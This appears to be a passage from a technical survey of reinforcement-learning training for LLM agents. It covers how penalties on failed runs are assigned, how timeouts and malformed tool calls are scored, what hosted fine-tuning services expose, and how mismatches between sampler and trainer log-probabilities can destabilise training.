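- If the average advantage on tool-call tokens in a group is negative, the trainer adds a constant to raise it to zero. In the example, this adds 0.35 to each such token, so calls in failed runs still get −0.87.
- The trainer compares the average reward of runs that used the tool with that of runs that answered directly. It adjusts the tokens that begin a tool call or an answer accordingly.
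- The trainer also imitates tool calls from earlier successful runs.

Across six mathematics benchmarks, TACA raised the average score from 28.6% to 33.2% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 39.9% to 43.5% for a 3-billion-parameter one. Removing any one of the three changes lowered the smaller model's score by about 3 points. On programming problems, the average test score rose from 42.0 to 53.7, but more than half of that gain came from one of the four problem sources, where the score rose from 25 to 50. Correcting the penalties on tool calls appears to help, but replaying successful runs contributed as much.

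*FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs each task once and uses the average reward of the whole batch as the baseline, so a failure has no successful run on the same task to cancel the penalty on shared steps. An optional version adds a simpler rule, which ranks the tokens of each failed run by entropy and penalises only the most uncertain ones. The paper's data on terminal tasks give this rule some support, since 72% of the places marked as causing a failure were among the most uncertain fifth of the run's tokens.

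They tested the rule on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that could run Python code. The accuracies are the best each version reached during training.

| Share of failed-run tokens penalised | Best average accuracy | Tool calls per run, steps 601–700 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 37.0% | 3.30 |
| 90% | 39.4% | 3.72 |
| 20% | 32.2% | 0.03 |
| 0% | 13.1% | 0.00 |

The model almost stopped using its tool when only the most uncertain fifth of tokens were penalised, even though those tokens should have included most of the mistakes. The small gain from sparing 10% of tokens is also hard to interpret, because the spared tokens are the ones the model was most certain of, and a penalty barely changes the probability of such tokens. On mathematics without tools, sparing 10% of tokens peaked 0.8 points higher than penalising all of them but finished at the same level.

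The two studies describe different problems, although their findings on penalties seem to conflict. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* attributes worse tool calls to penalties, but its model kept calling the tool. Hu and colleagues found that removing penalties ended tool use altogether. TACA also keeps the difference in advantage between calls in passing and failing runs, whereas the entropy rule removes the penalty from most tokens in failed runs.

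Both studies had similar findings about length. Hu and colleagues trained from the same checkpoint in two ways, giving equal weight to each run or to each token. After about 150 updates with equal weight per token, responses had grown from 2,573 to 3,947 tokens and tool calls had fallen from 3.87 to 2.18 per run. With equal weight per run, both stayed nearly constant. So preventing long failures from dominating the update may be a safer first step than trying to identify the faulty tokens.

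### Replaying a decision with another action

Similarity and entropy are indirect signs of a mistake, but in a software environment the trainer can test for one directly by restoring the container to an earlier state and seeing what happens after a different action.

In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) choose up to four decisions in each run, favouring uncertain ones and those that change files. At each, they restore the environment, sample a different action and let the agent continue to the end. The advantage at that step becomes the original run's reward minus the new branch's reward. The step therefore gets −1 if only the branch passes, +1 if only the original run passes, and 0 if both have the same result. All other steps keep their ordinary advantage.

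In the aiohttp example, suppose the agent edits the wrong function and fails. The edit gets −1 if a branch that edits a different function passes, and no penalty if that branch also fails.

A single branch is a noisy test. If two actions each lead to success 30% of the time, the step gets −1 in 21% of cases and +1 in another 21%, even though the actions are equally good. These errors cancel only over many runs. The method also tests at most four decisions in runs of up to 50 actions, so most steps in a long failed run still receive the ordinary penalty.

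The method nevertheless produced the clearest improvement on software repair. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B three times with replay and three times with GRPO, then tested it on SWE-bench Verified. After 24,000 ordinary runs, the average pass@1 was 41.7% with replay and 36.4% with GRPO. The branches raised the total compute from 188 to 321 GPU-hours. But when GRPO trained for the same time on the same hardware, it completed 37,824 runs and reached only 36.7%.

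Another control tested whether the gain came only from finding more successful runs. Li and colleagues kept the same branches and computing budget, but replaced a run with its branch whenever the branch did better, then applied ordinary GRPO. In this smaller experiment, GRPO scored 33.3%, the replacement method 34.4% and replay-based credit 36.2%. Using the branches to judge individual actions therefore worked better than using them as training examples. Since replay also changes the credit in successful runs, the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from fairer penalties on failures.

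The advantage depends on being able to restore earlier states reliably and with few resources. When Li and colleagues quadrupled the resources needed for saving, restoring and replaying, the method scored 33.2% and GRPO 33.4% on the same budget. They also limited training to tasks that gave consistent results in three reruns. An agent that sends emails or changes a live database can't return to an earlier state so easily.

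### Other explanations for the collapse

In *Gradient Coupling*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that interference also works in the opposite direction, because rewarding good actions makes similar bad actions more likely. For example, an agent trained to heat an apple in the microwave may walk to the microwave when asked to cool the apple in the fridge. They use this interference to explain poor performance on unfamiliar tasks, not sudden collapse, but it could also destabilise training.

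Liu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of different runs, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity between successful and failed runs was about 0.9 in ALFWorld, about 0.8 in ScienceWorld and about 0.2 on mathematics problems. By the earlier formula, passing runs lose probability at a similarity of 0.9 once g⁻ is 1.1 times as long as g⁺, while at 0.2 it would have to be five times as long. The comparison is rough because the runs came from different kinds of tasks, but it suggests that agents are much more exposed to displacement than mathematics models.

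Liu and colleagues found that NTHR's average score was lower than GRPO's for both models they tested in both environments. For the 3-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld, the average fell from 63.9% with GRPO to 60.4% with NTHR. This suggests that displacement is not the main problem, because if it were, NTHR should help agents most. The researchers suggest that the similar tokens in agents' runs are meaningful actions and plans, so sparing them removes useful penalties.

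Their own method also trains the model to judge whether actions were good or bad, which should make its hidden states for good and bad actions less alike. The average rose to 68.8% without any reduction in penalties. Some of the labels came from a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, so part of the gain may come from the extra information in those labels.

Other researchers blame the collapse on very improbable failed responses, which produce extreme importance ratios, or on differences between the probabilities computed by the sampler and the trainer. Deng and colleagues object that neither cause explains why PPO remains stable in similar conditions. PPO's second model can give a good search a positive advantage even in a run that later fails. This fits their account, but PPO also differs from GRPO in other ways, so its stability doesn't prove them right.

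Fresh sampling also limits how much displacement can explain. Averaged over many fresh runs on one task, g⁺ points towards a higher success rate and g⁻ points in exactly the opposite direction. So g⁺·g⁻ should be negative on average, and penalties should make passing runs more likely. Chance can reverse this in a small group, as in the three-token example, but a reversal in more than half of the samples suggests an additional cause. The single-update test rules out repeated updates on old runs. The remaining possibilities are an update too large for the small-step formula, the optimiser's rescaling of the gradient, or a mismatch between sampler and trainer.

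Several experiments could separate these explanations. Repeating the single-update test with identical probabilities in the sampler and trainer would show whether displacement needs a mismatch between the two. Removing the penalty only from correct first searches, and in a separate run from equally many random tokens, would test whether the penalties on those searches cause the collapse. Updating on successful runs alone, then measuring whether similar bad actions become more likely, would test for interference from rewards.

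## Whether a run that times out should count as a failure

The methods described so far treat a score of 0 as evidence that the agent did something wrong. But a run can also score 0 before any test has failed. In the aiohttp example, this could happen in four ways:

- The tests time out. The agent submits a fix, but the test suite doesn't finish within its limit.
- The agent exhausts its budget. It keeps rerunning its script until it reaches the limit on time, turns or tokens, and never submits.
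- The agent's output is malformed. It writes a tool call that the program running the agent can't read.
- The infrastructure breaks. The container doesn't start, or a server fails halfway through the run.

In DeepSWE, Together AI gives a test timeout the same 0 as any other failure and trains on it. But if the agent itself reaches its limit of 20 minutes, its maximum number of steps or its maximum context length, the trainer masks the entire run. The team calls this compact filtering, and it extends a rule from DAPO, a GRPO variant, which masks responses that reach the length limit.

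Test timeouts cause the least disagreement, though they aren't always the agent's fault. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from *Gradient Coupling*'s) used containers without internet access. Nine SWE-bench Verified problems then timed out whatever the agent submitted, because their tests need a connection. In training, a task like this only wastes compute, because every run in the group scores 0. Tests that finish in time only when the machine is lightly loaded are worse, because two identical fixes can get opposite advantages.

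### One group, four treatments

Suppose an agent attempts a repair task eight times. Two runs pass, four submit a fix that fails the tests, and two run out of time. The table gives the mean-centred advantages under four ways of handling the timeouts.

| Treatment of the timeouts | Pass | Tested failure | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored 0 and trained on | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Scored 0 and masked, but kept in the baseline | +0.75 | −0.25 | no gradient |
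| Removed from both the baseline and the update | +0.67 | −0.33 | no gradient |
| Scored −1 and trained on | +1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |

In the last row, the two timeouts lower the group's average to 0, so the tested failures no longer get a penalty. With three timeouts and three tested failures, the average would be −0.125 and each tested failure would get +0.125, so training would make failed fixes more likely.

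The methods in the two masking rows look almost the same but train the model towards different goals. If c is the probability that a run finishes and q is the probability that a finished run passes, the success rate is cq. In the example, c is 0.75 and q is 0.33. The model can improve by finishing more often, which raises c, or by doing better work in the runs that finish, which raises q.

If the trainer counts only finished runs, the average of R × ∇log π is ∇(cq) and the average of ∇log π is ∇c. With a baseline b, the average update is therefore ∇(cq) − b∇c. The baseline is cq if the timeouts stay in the group's average and q if they don't. For large groups, the four treatments give these average updates:

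scored 0 and trained on: c∇q + q∇c

masked but kept in the baseline: c∇q + (1 − c)q∇c

removed from both: c∇q

scored −1 and trained on: c∇q + (1 + q)∇c

Only the first treatment gives the true gradient of the success rate. Removing timeouts from both the update and the baseline removes the part of the gradient that favours finishing within the limit. If longer runs pass more often when they finish, training will then lengthen the runs, and will keep doing so even as more of them time out. Keeping timeouts in the baseline preserves some of that part of the gradient, because finished runs then score above the baseline on average. Only a quarter of it remains in the example, but the share grows as timeouts become more common, so this treatment is partly self-correcting.

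*EasyPPO* (2026) reports results that match this calculation. PPO trains a policy and a second model that predicts the reward, and a trainer can filter truncated runs (those cut off at a limit) out of either model's training or both. Without any filtering, the reward collapsed repeatedly. Filtering both raised the reward of the runs that finished, but the overall reward stayed low and the share of truncated runs approached 100%, so the trainer was discarding nearly everything the model produced. Filtering only the policy's update was the most stable option and gave the highest overall score.

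### Why some trainers mask exhausted budgets

Together AI trained Qwen3-14B with and without compact filtering and found that the filter prevented or delayed a collapse in reward. Their explanation is that training without the filter rewards accidental passes. An agent may fix the bug in its first ten steps, fail to notice, and go on editing unrelated files until it hits the limit. If the tests still pass, the whole run is rewarded, including the pointless edits. The filter restricts rewards to runs in which the agent chose to submit, which should encourage it to test its work until it is confident.

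This is a good argument for withholding the reward, but a score of 0 also does that. It doesn't explain why a run that hit the limit with a broken patch should go unpenalized. Together AI also credit the filter with getting the agent to take more steps and reason less within each one. They show this only for a training run with the filter on, so the change might have happened without it.

A better reason not to penalize runs that time out is that hitting a limit is weak evidence of a mistake. The agent may have been working sensibly on a hard problem and might have finished with a higher limit. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, warns of the same problem in testing, where a short output limit can cause a capable reasoning model to be marked wrong.

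Agents often train under tighter limits than they will face later. Zhang and colleagues allowed 150 steps and about 96,000 response tokens in the later stage of training on software repair, but 300 steps and about 240,000 tokens in the final test. During training, once at least 80% of a group's runs had finished, the system also ended any run that had taken 2,400 seconds, instead of the normal 3,600. In a group of eight, this rule affects only the slowest run, and whether that run is cut off depends partly on how fast the other seven were.

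Whether a timeout should count as a failure depends on what the trainer wants to optimise. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that cutting runs short can give a correct gradient for success within the limit, but generally not for success without a limit. If users will impose the same limit, success within it is the right goal and a timeout is a real failure. The survey cites ESPO, a method that stops runs early and counts each stopped run as a failure. Its reported rate of stopping runs that would have succeeded is 2.7%, low enough to make this reasonable.

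*SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), which trains research agents, combines masking with pressure to finish. It gives truncated and other void runs a score of −α, includes that score in the group's statistics, and then masks those runs. With α at 1 and mean-centring, the passes in the example would get +1, the tested failures 0 and the timeouts no gradient. The average update becomes c∇q + (1 − c)(q + α)∇c, so the model still learns to finish, but only from runs that finished. The steps of a truncated run get no direct penalty, but the penalty on fixes that failed the tests is weaker, just as it is when timeouts are scored at −1.

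Evidence from coding models suggests that training shouldn't mask every truncated response. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), more masking made responses grow faster and settle closer to the length limit, though masking 30% of truncated responses lengthened the output about as quickly as masking all of them. With more masking, performance rose faster at first but reached a lower peak, and responses became less varied. The best results came from masking a truncated response only if it wasn't judged incorrect and didn't repeat itself, so wrong or repetitive responses kept their penalty. Liu and colleagues note that Golubev and colleagues raise the same concern about agents, since masking runs that loop until they hit the limit can remove useful negative feedback.

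### When the unsubmitted patch works

A trainer can score a truncated run by testing whatever the agent had done when it stopped. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *SWE-Master* for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that had first learned from stronger models' runs. Early in reinforcement learning, about 20% of its runs reached a limit without submitting. The team tested the patches from those runs and found that 24.3% resolved the issue, so about 5% of all runs were successes that the trainer had scored as failures.

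Their explanation is nearly the opposite of Together AI's. They attribute the missing submissions mainly to the agent's lack of confidence, since it kept writing new tests and revising code that already worked. Sometimes it wrote a test so strict that its own correct fix failed. On this view, the useful work in the run deserves some credit, and the agent needs to learn when to stop.

Each explanation could be true of some runs. Testing the code after each edit would help show which one applies to a given run, but neither team reports doing this. If the patch passed early and the agent then only reran tests, it was being overcautious. If the agent went on to make unrelated edits, Together AI's description fits better.

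Song and colleagues tried three treatments of truncated runs. When they scored these runs 0, the reward fell and eventually collapsed. It also declined steadily and collapsed under DeepSWE's treatment, which they describe as a score of 0 plus masking. The third treatment kept training stable by forcing a submission at the limit and giving half the usual reward if the patch passed. It raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 57.8% to 61.4%, and a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 27.6% to 33.4%.

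These results don't settle whether to mask or penalise a truncated failure, because both treatments failed and the one that worked also kept truncated runs that had succeeded. The team suggests that masking worked for DeepSWE because DeepSWE wasn't first trained on long example runs and used easier tasks. Masking may also have failed here because, by the calculation above, it preserves only a fifth of the push towards finishing when 20% of runs are truncated. But that can't be the whole explanation, because scoring the runs 0 preserves all of that push and training still collapsed.

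Half credit for a working patch that wasn't submitted reinforces that behaviour while the task is hard, but penalises it once most runs submit on time. Suppose one of the two timeouts in the example has a working patch and gets 0.5. The group's average becomes 0.31, and subtracting it leaves +0.69 for each submitted pass, +0.19 for the unsubmitted pass and −0.31 for each failure. If the model later improves and a group contains six submitted passes, one unsubmitted pass and one failure, the average is 0.81, which leaves −0.31 for the unsubmitted pass.

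The table compares how the teams score an agent that exhausts its budget, depending on whether its unsubmitted work would pass.

| Team | Work passes | Work fails |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | masked | masked |
| Song and colleagues | 0.5 | 0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, software and terminal tasks | 0.8 | 0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, office tasks | 0 | 0 |
| Liu and colleagues | 0 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues use different rules for office and software tasks. Office tasks, such as sorting email or checking a calendar, rarely need many steps, so an agent that runs out of budget on one has probably been repeating calls or writing invalid ones. A software agent that runs out may just have a lot to do, so they test its work and deduct 20%.

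In every row except the first, the trainer still penalises a truncated run whose work fails. The teams disagree more about runs whose work passes but was never submitted, though that choice may matter less than it seems. Liu and colleagues gave such runs no credit and brought Qwen3.5-4B to 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified. FrogNano, built on the same model, gave them partial credit and reached 61.5%. The systems differed in many other ways, including their tasks and the number of runs, so these results show only that either rule can work.

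An agent can adapt more easily to a limit it knows about. Song and colleagues had the environment report the number of remaining steps after every turn. After training, the agent had learned to use nearly all the turns allowed, and its runs on the benchmark clustered between 120 and 140 turns, just below the limit of 150. Its success rate rose with the limit up to about 125 turns, then levelled off.

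Liu and colleagues penalized length throughout the run, instead of only at the limit, by counting input tokens and turns. The penalty helped at first, and the model reached 60.0% on SWE-bench Verified after 250 updates, but by update 350 it had fallen to 20.3%. Such a penalty also favors failing quickly, because an agent that stops after two turns receives almost no penalty and can score better than one that works honestly for 100 turns and fails.

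### Malformed output and the reward gate

A malformed tool call is easier to blame on the agent than a timeout, since the model wrote every token of the call. But many agent programs respond to a bad call with a hint about the correct format and let the run continue. If the agent eventually passes the tests, the trainer reinforces the malformed call too. Liu and colleagues concluded that this rewards the model for behaviour that the software had corrected.

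Their solution is a reward gate that lets a run earn a reward only if the agent explicitly submits its work. An invalid format, a duplicated tool call or an exhausted budget ends the run immediately with a score of 0, and the trainer includes that 0 when it calculates the group's advantages.

They developed the gate using an artificial stress test. They chose 160 repair tasks that Qwen3.5-4B had solved at least once in four attempts, then trained it repeatedly on those tasks, with five runs per task. Since the model can already solve every task some of the time, a sound trainer should raise the success rate to nearly 100% and keep it there. Ordinary training rarely repeats tasks this often, so a fault that makes the model lose skills almost as fast as it gains them may go unnoticed.

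| Training set-up | Success rate on the 160 tasks |
|---|---|
| Public Prime-RL recipe | about 70%, then a collapse by epoch 11 |
| Public SkyRL recipe | about 70%, then unstable |
| Reward gate | 74.5% plateau, then a collapse from epoch 42 |
| Reward gate and raw-format check | around 80%, with a peak of 87.3% |
| The same, with system fixes | 93.0% over epochs 100–150, 95.8% over epochs 200–230 |

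At one point in the SkyRL training run, the share of agent runs that ended in a submission dropped from 96% to 61%, and the success rate fell to 36.2%. The success rate recovered within two updates.

The gate alone wasn't enough because it inspected each call only after a parser had turned the model's text into a command, and parsers tend to accept malformed text. Liu and colleagues wrote 13 malformed turns and fed them to four public training frameworks, which still executed most of the ones that applied to them. One call contained the same parameter twice, and every public parser for that format kept the second value, so a command to delete a directory ran instead of one to list files. The gate let six of the 13 through. The raw-format check, which examines the model's text before parsing, rejected all of them, and training with it didn't collapse.

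The final improvement came from changes to the sampler and trainer, such as making them calculate token probabilities more consistently. The gate and the format check were still needed, because the Prime-RL recipe and the gate alone still collapsed when the team repeated them with these changes. However, a repeat labelled as the raw-format check stayed below 60%, and the paper doesn't explain how it differed from the run that reached 95.8%, so the results may vary more between runs than the table suggests.

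The stress test is strong evidence against rewarding malformed output, since the gated run developed format problems as it collapsed and the stricter check prevented this. It provides much less evidence on whether timeouts should count as failures, because the gate changed the treatment of submissions, duplicate calls, formats and budgets all at once, and no version masked exhausted budgets while keeping the other rules.

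Zhang and colleagues reached a similar rule for malformed calls after training collapsed three times on their office tasks, where a language model did part of the scoring. At step 93, one run earned the full reward although the parser had rejected 90 calls in 144 turns. At step 95, all 256 office runs in the training data contained rejected calls, which affected 94.3% of the agent's turns. The team went back to an earlier checkpoint and deducted 0.1 for each format error, but training deteriorated again at step 146. They restarted with smaller budgets, but training collapsed again at step 187. They then ended each run at its first malformed call and scored it 0, and training stayed stable until this stage ended at step 270. Each repair built on the previous ones, so the last rule may not have been enough on its own. *SynPlanResearch-R1* reports that smaller models such as Qwen3-4B also often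 began to write many invalid calls after about 40 steps.

In their later training runs, Liu and colleagues gave a score of −1 to a malformed call, an incorrect submission command or a single response that hit its own length limit, but still gave 0 to a run that used up its total budget. They argue that a bad call on turn three doesn't show whether the model can fix the bug, whereas an agent that runs out of turns has made a genuine attempt. Penalising an exhausted budget more heavily than an ordinary failure would discourage exploration.

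The lower score has a side effect in groups without a pass. If seven runs fail the tests and one writes a malformed call, the average is −0.125. The malformed run gets −0.875 and each ordinary failure gets +0.125. Training then makes seven failed attempts more likely, when the group would otherwise have produced no gradient. This teaches the model to write valid calls, but it also reinforces whatever else those seven runs have in common. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 65.0% on SWE-bench Verified under the new rule, compared with 62.0% under the old one. The team had also improved the training tasks, so the gain can't be credited to the lower score.

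### Infrastructure failures

The teams that describe a rule for infrastructure failures all exclude the affected runs from the update. Zhang and colleagues remove these runs from both the baseline and the gradient, and they skip any group with fewer than two valid runs left. Song and colleagues leave runs out of the reward calculation and the update when the container doesn't start.

The earlier formulas show why this treatment suits broken containers but is risky for exhausted budgets. Nothing the agent writes can affect whether its container starts, so ∇c is 0 and all four treatments have the same average update, c∇q. Removing the runs therefore avoids noise without changing the average update. If seven runs pass and the eighth has no working container, scoring the eighth as a failure would give it GRPO's heaviest penalty. Masking its loss but leaving its 0 in the baseline would give the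 seven passes a small positive advantage (+0.125 with mean-centring), although the group contains no real failure to compare them with. Removing it from both the loss and the baseline leaves seven equal scores and no gradient.

The rule is harder to apply when something breaks during the run. An agent might start a command that uses so much memory that the operating system kills the container. Liu and colleagues let hundreds of containers share one machine's memory and acknowledge that memory use could grow too fast for their safeguards. If the trainer masks every crash, the agent never learns to avoid such commands. Running the same commands in a fresh container would show whether they cause the crash.

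A slow server can make a competent agent exceed a time limit. DeepSWE's 20-minute limit covers both the time the model takes to write and the time its commands take to run. Liu and colleagues found one of their six sampling engines handling 186 requests while the others had 8 each, so an agent's speed could depend heavily on which engine it used. A busy server doesn't change how many turns or tokens an agent uses, so limits on those avoid this problem.

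## Which token log-probabilities the training needs

Fine-tuning on successful runs needs little more than their text, but penalising failed runs usually also requires the log-probability that the sampler assigned to each token. Errors in these recorded log-probabilities can distort penalties more than rewards, because PPO's clipping sets no upper limit on the importance ratio of a penalised token.

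### Four quantities with similar names

The trainer's own log-probability is the one that training changes. The update uses its gradient, which only software that holds the weights can compute.

The sampler records each token's log-probability when it draws the token. Training uses this value as a constant, with no gradient, in the denominator of the importance ratio.

Some trainers penalise the policy for drifting from a reference model, which is a frozen model, usually the one that training started from. They measure drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over tokens drawn from the policy, of the policy's log-probability minus the reference model's. The trainer estimates this average from the tokens in the run, so it needs the reference model's log-probabilities only for those tokens.

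A common per-token estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model is r − log r − 1, where r is the reference's probability for the token divided by the policy's. *DeepSeek-V3.2* warns that the gradient of this estimate can grow without limit when the policy makes a token much rarer than the reference does. If the reference gives a token probability 0.1 and the policy gives it 0.001, r is 100, and the estimate pushes the token's log-probability up with a weight of r − 1 = 99. DeepSeek multiplies the estimate by the importance ratio before taking the gradient. If the current policy generated the run, this reduces the weight to log r, or about 4.6.

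The full distribution is the probability of every token in the vocabulary at each position. It gives the exact divergence between two models, instead of an estimate from the one sampled token. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, use it to discard any run in which the sampler and the trainer differ too much at even one position. Storing the full distribution for a run of 20,000 tokens takes 6 gigabytes, with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and two bytes per number. Baseten, a company that hosts model training, offers a loss that by default stores only the 128 most likely tokens at each position.

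Even an exact check of the divergence may guarantee very little. Suppose a response has 4,096 tokens and the divergence is at most 0.0001 at every position. The classical theory then guarantees only that the trainer's predicted improvement is wrong by less than 1,677, although the reward can't exceed 1. Li and colleagues lower this limit to between 4.1 and 8.2, which is still larger than the range of the reward.

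The table shows what each training method needs.

| Method | Trainer's, with gradient | Sampler's record | Reference model's | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on successes | yes | no | no | no |
| One on-policy REINFORCE step | yes | no, if sampler and trainer agree | only for a KL penalty | no |
| Several PPO or GRPO steps per batch | yes | yes, or a value the trainer recomputes before the first step | only for a KL penalty | no |
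| Corrected asynchronous training (sampling continues during updates) | yes | yes | only for a KL penalty | only for exact divergence checks |

### Why returned numbers can't replace the weights

Suppose a closed model's interface returns a log-probability of −1.2 for a token in a failed run. The token's probability is then 0.30, and by the softmax rule a penalty should lower its logit by 0.70 times the size of the advantage. But the logit depends on billions of weights, and which of them to change, and in which direction, can't be determined from −1.2 alone. Two models can give the same token the same probability and need different changes to their weights. Finding the right changes by nudging each weight and reading the new log-probability would require permission to change the weights.

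The customer doesn't have to hold the weights, as long as the service computes the gradient. Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 202* explains how to do this with Tinker, the company's hosted training service. Tinker returns the log-probabilities, and the customer's program calculates a loss and its derivative with respect to each log-probability. Tinker then combines these derivatives with the gradient of each log-probability to update the weights. Custom losses take 1.5 times as much computation as built-in ones because the model has to process the run an extra time.

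### What hosted services allow

Tinker's built-in losses cover most of the methods in the table. According to Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions*, the main reinforcement-learning losses take the sampled token, the log-probability the sampler gave it and the advantage at each position. An advantage of 0 removes the position from the loss. The losses also accept negative advantages, which Thinking Machines says are used to discourage tokens. A customer can therefore ignore failed runs, penalise them whole or penalise only chosen tokens by changing only the advantages.

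Fireworks offers a similar service, with software that records the exact tokens and log-probabilities of agent runs. Its training recipe computes GRPO advantages, some of which are negative in any group with mixed results, so it must handle negative values. Fireworks also lets customers run a model without updating it to get reference log-probabilities. Baseten takes the same inputs as Tinker and offers one loss with a separate limit for failures. With this loss, the trainer stops lowering a penalised token's probability once it has fallen by more than a set amount.

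OpenAI's service gives customers much less control. In OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the customer supplies prompts and a grader, and the platform samples responses, scores them and updates the model. Low-scoring outputs become less likely, but the customer can't set an advantage or mask a token. OpenAI is winding down the service, which supports only the reasoning model o4-mini. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations new to fine-tuning lost access on May 7, 2026, and from January 6, 2027, the remaining customers can't start new jobs. OpenAI had scheduled o4-mini's shutdown for October 23, 2026, which would leave the method without a supported model.

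Microsoft (2026) was still extending its o4-mini service in April. Amazon's cloud division, AWS (2026), extended its service to open-weight models in February. The AWS service also automates the whole process.

Closed models don't always return log-probabilities. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes a GPT-5 series error message according to which reasoning models don't support them. Another post, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, reports that they were returned with reasoning switched off. An agent's run includes its reasoning, so log-probabilities for the visible answer alone wouldn't be enough to calculate the run's ratio.

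### Training on the tokens that the model sampled

A recorded log-probability is useful only if it belongs to the right token, and a tokeniser can split the same text in more than one way. *No More Retokenization Drift*, from the developers of the vLLM sampler, gives the example of a model that writes HAVING as the tokens H and AVING. If the software saves only the text and tokenises it again for training, it may get HAV and ING instead.

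Suppose the model gave H a probability of 0.6 and HAV 0.001, and the run failed. The trainer would then penalise HAV, which the model never wrote. Most of the probability that HAV lost would go to H, so the penalty would make the token the model actually wrote in the failed run more likely. An importance ratio can't fix this, because the sampler never recorded a probability for HAV. Success-only training is less sensitive to the problem, since HAV and ING still spell the right word.

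Agents are especially prone to this error because the surrounding program has to turn tokens into text to find the tool call. Many programs convert the call into a structured object and later write it back as text, which can change the spacing. According to vLLM, some parsers also correct the model's syntax errors. The trainer then never receives the malformed output that Liu and colleagues' raw-format check was meant to catch. Another cause is the chat template, which adds markers around each message and can differ between the sampler's software and the trainer's.

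The remedy is known as token-in, token-out. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) states it as one rule, "never re-encode tokens you've decoded." The program keeps the sampled token IDs in a list and decodes a copy to find the tool call. When the tool replies, the program tokenises only the reply and appends the new IDs to the list. It can build the loss mask at the same time.

This works only if adding a tool reply leaves the earlier part of the conversation unchanged. Hugging Face tested 19 model families, and all but Qwen3 passed. Qwen3's template puts an empty reasoning block in the last model turn and removes it when a tool reply follows. A one-line change fixes this. Samplers must also return token IDs, which vLLM now does on request.

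Some agents deliberately rewrite their history, for example by replacing old turns with a summary when the context fills up. Hugging Face recommends treating everything before the last rewrite as a fixed prompt and training only on what follows, which may leave a few hundred tokens out of tens of thousands to train on. Fireworks instead splits the run into segments, each starting with the prompt the model saw, and gives every segment the same advantage. This keeps the early actions in training and is consistent with REINFORCE, which needs only each action's probability given the text the model saw.

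### Identical weights, different probabilities

Even with the right tokens and identical weights, the sampler and the trainer can calculate different probabilities. Developers optimise samplers for fast generation and trainers for computing gradients, so the two programs often add the same numbers in different orders. Because computers round, the order can change the result. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 256 is 258. Adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, because each sum rounds back down, but adding the two 1s together first and then adding 256 gives 258.

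*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the sampler's and trainer's log-probabilities for each token of one sentence from Qwen3-8B. Most nearly matched, but after "The problem states", the sampler's most likely next token was "that", while the trainer's was a colon and a line break. In training runs with a smaller model, the average difference in log-probability was small, but the largest differences were close to 1, which is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

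In Arctic-SWE, Liu and colleagues measured the mismatch by averaging ω − log ω − 1 over the model's tokens, where ω is the trainer's probability for a token divided by the probability the sampler recorded. This average, called the mismatch KL, started at about 0.0003. Their Qwen3.5 model is sensitive to rounding because part of it repeatedly updates an internal state as it processes tokens. When they kept that state and some related calculations in 32-bit precision in both the trainer and the sampler, the mismatch KL fell to 0.00012 and generation did not slow down.

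For small differences, ω − log ω − 1 is about half the square of the difference in log-probability, so the typical difference per token fell from about 0.024 to 0.015. Some of the remaining difference may have come from changed weights, because their trainer updates the model while runs are in progress.

Differences this small still matter in a long run. Suppose each token's log-probability has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02. Over 20,000 tokens, the total error has a standard deviation of 0.02 × √20,000 = 2.83. A run one standard deviation above the average has an importance ratio about 17 times the typical one (e^2.83). By the same calculation, the improvement in Arctic-SWE reduces this factor from about 32 to about 9.

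If the total error follows a bell curve, weighting whole runs by their exact ratios would make about 3,000 runs only as informative as one run without a mismatch. Errors that consistently have the same sign add up even faster. An average error of 0.001 per token would change the log ratio by 20, and therefore the ratio by a factor of nearly 500 million. Token-level ratios avoid these extremes, but each one corrects only for the choice of that token, not for how likely the sampler was to reach that point in the run.

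### Can the mismatch alone cause a collapse?

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* introduces VeXact, a sampler that uses the same model code as the trainer and fixes the order of every calculation, so its log-probabilities match the trainer's exactly. The paper compares VeXact with vLLM in REINFORCE training with a single update per batch, so every run came from the current weights. With vLLM, the training reward of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 0.574 by step 280 and then fell to 0.255, while with VeXact it rose to 0.753. The score on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067 with vLLM and rose to 0.534 with VeXact.

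This is strong evidence that the mismatch can cause a collapse even without stale runs. It makes the mismatch a more plausible explanation for the collapse of the search agents that Deng and colleagues studied. But the VeXact experiments used math problems answered in a single response, so they don't show how often the mismatch causes collapses in agents.

With GRPO, the denominator of the ratio can be either the probability the sampler recorded or one the trainer recomputes. Suppose the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.20, while the trainer gives it 0.25 with the same weights. The ratio is 0.25/0.20 = 1.25 with the sampler's record, but 0.25/0.25 = 1 with the recomputed value, which hides the mismatch.

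The second ratio is the correct one, but it interferes with clipping. With the usual limit of 1.2, the trainer would ignore this token in a successful run even before its first update. In a failed run, it would penalise the token at 1.25 times the normal strength. Li and colleagues give an extreme case in *Trust Region Masking*, in which the sampler's probability is 0.9 and the trainer's is 0.001. If the two were swapped, the ratio would be about 900, and a penalty on that token would be about 900 times too strong.

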